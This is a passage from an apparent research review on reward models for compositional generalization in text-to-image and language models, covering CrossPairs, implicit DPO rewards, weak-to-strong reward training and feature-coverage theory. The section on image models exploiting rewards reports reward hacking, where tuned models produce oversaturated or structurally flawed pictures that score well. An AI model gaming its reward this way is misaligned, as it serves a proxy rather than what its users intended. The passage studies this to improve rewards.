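where a(x) is the image's general appeal and m(x, c) is how well it matches the prompt. A reward model can predict many preferences from a(x) alone. With one image and two prompts, a(x) is the same on both sides and cancels out, so only the match can separate them. The researchers therefore added examples of this kind, which they call CrossPairs, to ordinary preference data. Lee and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2023, when they trained their reward model to pick out the true prompt from altered ones.

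The resulting reward model was better at both kinds of judgment. It beat other reward models on GenEval by an average of 4.0% when used to pick the best of several pictures, and by 5.5% when used for reinforcement learning. Updating fewer weights instead preserved little of the original ability, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't help.

Some rewards learned from preferences do improve composition. *DRM* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward model trained only on human preferences. The image model's GenEval score rose from 50% to 80% for counting and from 52% to 70% for giving objects the right colours. Flow-GRPO, which used GenEval's own grader as its reward, reached 95% and 86% from about the same starting points. The preference reward was not built for the test, yet its gain was about two-thirds as large as Flow-GRPO's in counting and about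 half as large in colouring. It is therefore hard to blame the older reward models' failures on preference data as such.

### The reward inside a DPO-tuned model

A DPO-tuned model contains an implicit reward model, whose score for an answer y to a prompt x is

β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

An implicit reward model gives an answer a high score if tuning made that answer more likely. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this score with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. They used three language models with two to seven billion parameters and trained each on one of three preference datasets. They then tested how well both reward models picked the preferred answer from a pair, either in the same dataset or in five others.

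The explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on the dataset used in training, at about 77% on average. On the other datasets, the explicit model averaged 66% and the implicit one 63%. The explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the largest gap was seven points. Both models lost more than ten points when the dataset changed, so changing the dataset affected accuracy much more than the choice of model did.

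A small difference in accuracy can still affect tuning. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO on a two-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with more varied preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned TÜLU 3 also scored lower than the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2, 55% to 70%. But those two models were trained on different data, so the type of reward may not explain the gap.

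One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also learn to write good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward picked the correct route from a pair 99.3% of the time, but the same model never produced a correct route.

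This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after tuning to its probability before. If tuning raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the route's reward is clearly positive, but the model will still almost never write it. This is a clear case of model error, since the reward is nearly perfect but the model never produces the routes it favors.

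Razin and colleagues instead trace the weakness to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the answer's specific words. Making one phrase more likely can make other phrases with the same meaning less likely, because the probabilities of all possible phrases must add up to 1. In one experiment, the models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still got every pair right, while the implicit models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

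A change of subject gave different results:

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| | Same chat, answers paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97% | 97% |
| | Mathematics in another form | 99% | 52% |
| | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

So Lin and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every kind of shift. The implicit reward did ten points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues did not determine why. Neither team held out combinations of familiar concepts. An answer that combines two familiar instructions may use mostly familiar words, so we can't infer from the failure on paraphrases how well an implicit reward would judge it.

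### Rewards trained on one set of preferences and tested on another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's judgments. This "weak-to-strong" training imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A small model of one or two billion parameters learned from real preference labels and then labelled new examples. An eight-billion-parameter model learned from the small model's labels. The researchers used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one and testing on the other two in the same group.

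The larger model often beat its teacher on the dataset used in training, but that advantage was a poor guide to its advantage on other datasets, which could be smaller or larger. A Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 3.1 points more accurate than its teacher on that data but no more accurate on the RAIL dataset. Another, trained on UltraFeedback, beat its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and 5.8 on HelpSteer3.

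Le and colleagues suspected that training had distorted useful features from pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the model when its internal representation of an answer moves away from the pretrained model's. This usually helped, but one Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Weak labels caused very little of the remaining problem. On unfamiliar datasets, models trained with ANCHOR were 5.45 points less accurate on average than models trained directly on real labels from those datasets. Training on real labels from the original dataset instead still left a gap of 5.22 points.

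Some of those 5.22 points may not be errors. The datasets differ in who judged the answers and by what standard, as well as in the prompts and answers themselves. For example, UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, while Anthropic's come from people. A reward model could apply one dataset's standard perfectly and still disagree with the other's labels. A test of new combinations should keep the judges and instructions the same for the training and held-out pairs, so that only the combination changes.

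### When other combinations are enough

Li and colleagues prove that tuning on a limited set of prompts can be enough under certain conditions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of numbers describing a prompt and an answer, and θ gives each number a weight. They compare the tuned model with the best possible one on the objective that combines reward with a KL penalty. With n tuning prompts, the gap between them is at most a constant divided by √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts therefore cut the limit roughly in half.

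The theorem assumes the true reward is known, so it covers model error but not reward error. It is also far from practical. For stochastic gradient ascent, the studied method closest to ordinary training, the proof requires n⁴ steps to reach this rate, which is a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts.

The main condition is feature coverage. Training can determine a feature's value only if answers to the tuning prompts differ in that feature. If every answer is polite, for example, the scores contain no information about the value of politeness. Li and colleagues require that the features of any answer to any prompt be almost entirely a mixture of features that varied among the tuning answers. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

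A new combination can meet this condition. Suppose answers can be detailed or brief, and can use plain words or technical terms. The tuning data include three of the four types, with these rewards:

| | Plain words | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 1 |
| Brief | 2 | not in tuning |

We can describe each answer with two numbers, one for brevity and one for technical terms. The three familiar types are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A brief, technical answer is (1, 1), which is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If rewards are additive, its reward is the sum of theirs, 2 + 1 = 3, which can be worked out from the tuning data alone.

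But perhaps readers like technical terms only when the answer has room to define them. The true reward for a brief, technical answer might then be −1. To represent this, the list needs a third number that is 1 only when an answer is both brief and technical. The new answer becomes (1, 1, 1), while the familiar ones are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Every mixture of the familiar answers has a 0 in the third place, so (0, 0, 1) is left over no matter how many more examples of those three types are added. An additive reward model would give the new answer a 3, the highest score in the table, and tuning would push the language model towards an answer that readers dislike.

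Whether a picture is correct also depends on interactions. A picture of a blue dog and a red cat contains every object and colour in the prompt "a red dog and a blue cat", so a reward that only adds up objects and colours can't give the picture a lower score for swapping them. But some interactions are common to many combinations. The feature "each object has the colour the prompt gives it" applies to green dogs as much as to red ones. If the tuning pictures include right and wrong examples of other pairs, a reward based on that feature can also work for red dogs. Generalization is difficult when a particular pair has its own effect, as brevity and technical terms do above.

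### How image models exploit different rewards

A reward can also become less accurate during tuning, because the image model starts to produce pictures unlike those the reward model was trained to judge. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro on several rewards while tracking other measures of quality.

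When the reward was HPS, a model of human preferences, the pictures became vivid and oversaturated. Scores for beauty rose, but scores for drawing the requested objects fell. After about 1,200 steps, the measures began to collapse. When the reward was an object detector or a model trained to check pictures against prompts, the pictures became simple scenes centred on the requested objects. They matched the prompts better but lost beauty and variety. A KL penalty limited this kind of damage in Flow-GRPO, but it also restrains useful changes.

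Every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, led to pictures with structural flaws, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a sound and a flawed picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, because it still detects a chair as a chair when one leg is twisted.

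They then built ArtifactReward, which prompts a vision-language model to say whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the prompt using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the picture without such flaws higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows the results of adding it to other rewards for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. GPT-4o scored the pictures from 0 to 1 on a separate benchmark, WISE.

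| Reward used in tuning | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward made the pictures much more realistic but barely changed how well they matched the prompt. With HPS, the match remained worse than before any tuning. The match improved most when the team combined HPS with the detector, a reward that checks for the requested objects. On the smaller version of Janus-Pro, ArtifactReward improved the match slightly more, by up to 0.025. WISE mostly tests knowledge (one prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival), so we can learn little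 about new combinations from these scores.

### One question for each part

Another remedy is to split the reward into separate questions about each part of a request, as Soft-TIFA does for grading, so that each question is familiar even if the whole request is new. Wan and Chang add that people find it hard to choose between two pictures that each get different parts of a crowded scene right, so an overall preference can be unreliable.

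Several results support the idea. Stable Diffusion 2 got more subjects right after Wan and Chang tuned it on split scores, and partial credit helped Flow-GRPO learn from prompts it never got completely right. In text tasks, Fu and Liu's composite reward outperformed the binary one most clearly on SCAN's longer commands, though with only one of their two models.

Whether a reward catches wrong combinations depends heavily on how researchers divide the request. For "jump twice and turn left", Fu and Liu's composite reward gives full marks to two left turns and a jump, because this wrong answer has the right primitives and the right A A B pattern. This mistake is the text equivalent of swapping the dog's and the cat's colours in an image. The question "Is the dog red?" catches that swap because it asks about the animal and the colour together, while "Is there a dog?" and "Is anything red?" would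 miss it.

Evidence is mixed on whether scoring each part of a prompt separately matches human judgments better than scoring the whole prompt at once. *CARINOX* (2025) notes that VQAScore, which scores the whole prompt, agrees with people better than TIFA, an earlier method that asks separate questions. Kamath and colleagues found that their newer Soft-TIFA agrees with people better than VQAScore. Because the two comparisons used different versions of the question method, splitting may help only when the model answering the questions is good enough. The independence baseline applies to graders too. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would give a perfect ten-part picture full marks only about 60% of the time.

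A picture can also pass every question and still be poor. Wan and Chang noticed that strong image models sometimes drew a turtle and a desk in two separate scenes, like two photographs pasted together. When they had GPT-4o check whether the objects appeared together in one natural scene, only 40% to 72% of pictures from each of the five best models passed, even though the best of these models got 93.5% of subjects right. Wan and Chang hadn't tuned these models on split scores, so this doesn't show that such tuning causes the problem, but a reward made only of those questions wouldn't discourage it. Adding a question about the whole scene would be a simple fix if the model answering it can judge unfamiliar scenes. A purple flamingo beside a metal croissant may look unnatural even when the user asked for exactly that.
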